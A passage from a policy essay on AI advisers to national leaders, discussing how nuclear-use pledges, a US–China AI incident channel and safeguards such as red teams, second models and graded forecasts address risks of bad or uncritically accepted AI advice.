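No government can fix its rival's adviser, so fully addressing shared mistakes would take some cooperation. The best-known commitment so far is narrow. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement usefully rules out a system that launches missiles on its own.

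A pledge that a human will make the decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't cover advice. An AI adviser could tell a president there is a 90% chance of a nuclear attack within the hour and rank striking first as the best option. If his staff have no other estimate and he orders the strike, he has still kept the pledge, because a human made the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the pledge protects only his formal authority, not his real authority.

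Extending the pledge would be difficult because the two sides would have to agree on how much a leader must know independently before acting, and neither would let the other inspect what its leader reads. A more practical rule would be never to use force on a warning that comes from AI alone. Rivals couldn't verify that either, but each has a selfish reason to follow it and could adopt it without waiting for the other. However, confirming a warning by other means takes time, and leaders have the least time when missiles may already be in the air.

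After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could guard against bad advice better than the nuclear pledge, if officials used it to check claims. Before sending aircraft towards the Chinese ship, American officials could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying. But Beijing might have lied, and if the cargo really had been nuclear, the call would have warned Beijing.

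A channel could also help when each leader's AI adviser has predicted that the other leader will back down. If both leaders disclosed this, they would see that they were heading for a collision. But in a confrontation, each side would gain by claiming that its adviser expected the other to yield, whatever the adviser had said. The two governments would probably have to exchange forecasts before a dispute began, perhaps by having officials from both countries give their models the same hypothetical crises and compare the answers.

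### Matching safeguards to dangers

An office with little money could start by grading forecasts and writing down its own estimates before consulting the AI, since both are cheap and neither requires permission. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that staff carry out each safeguard properly.

| Safeguard | Approval without evaluation | Epistemic capture | Rivals making the same mistake |
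|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping prompts and answers | Shows afterwards who checked what | Helps if someone re-asks the questions while the leader is in office | No effect |
| Multiple advocacy and red teams | Strong, given time and well-informed advocates | Strong, if the advocates use different sources | Some, if a red team asks what the rival's adviser is saying |
| A second model | Flags answers that need human work | Some, if its errors are measurably different | Slight |
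| Graded forecasts | Tells reviewers which kinds of advice to doubt | Exposes steady bias on routine questions | Slight |
| Labels and named officials | Strong, if the officials can see the evidence | Weak | No effect |
| Exercises without AI | Keep people able to evaluate advice | Some, though software may still choose what they read | Slight |
| State-built or state-hosted models | No effect | Reduce the supplier's influence and increase the government's | Uncertain, and an open model is easier for a rival to copy |
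| Purchasing rules on neutrality | No effect | Weak, with possible exceptions for national security | No effect |
| Pledge of human control over nuclear use | Requires a human decision, but not an informed one | No effect | Stops an automatic launch, but not two badly advised leaders |
| Incident channel between rivals | Lets officials check an alarming claim | Slight | Some, if the two sides are honest |
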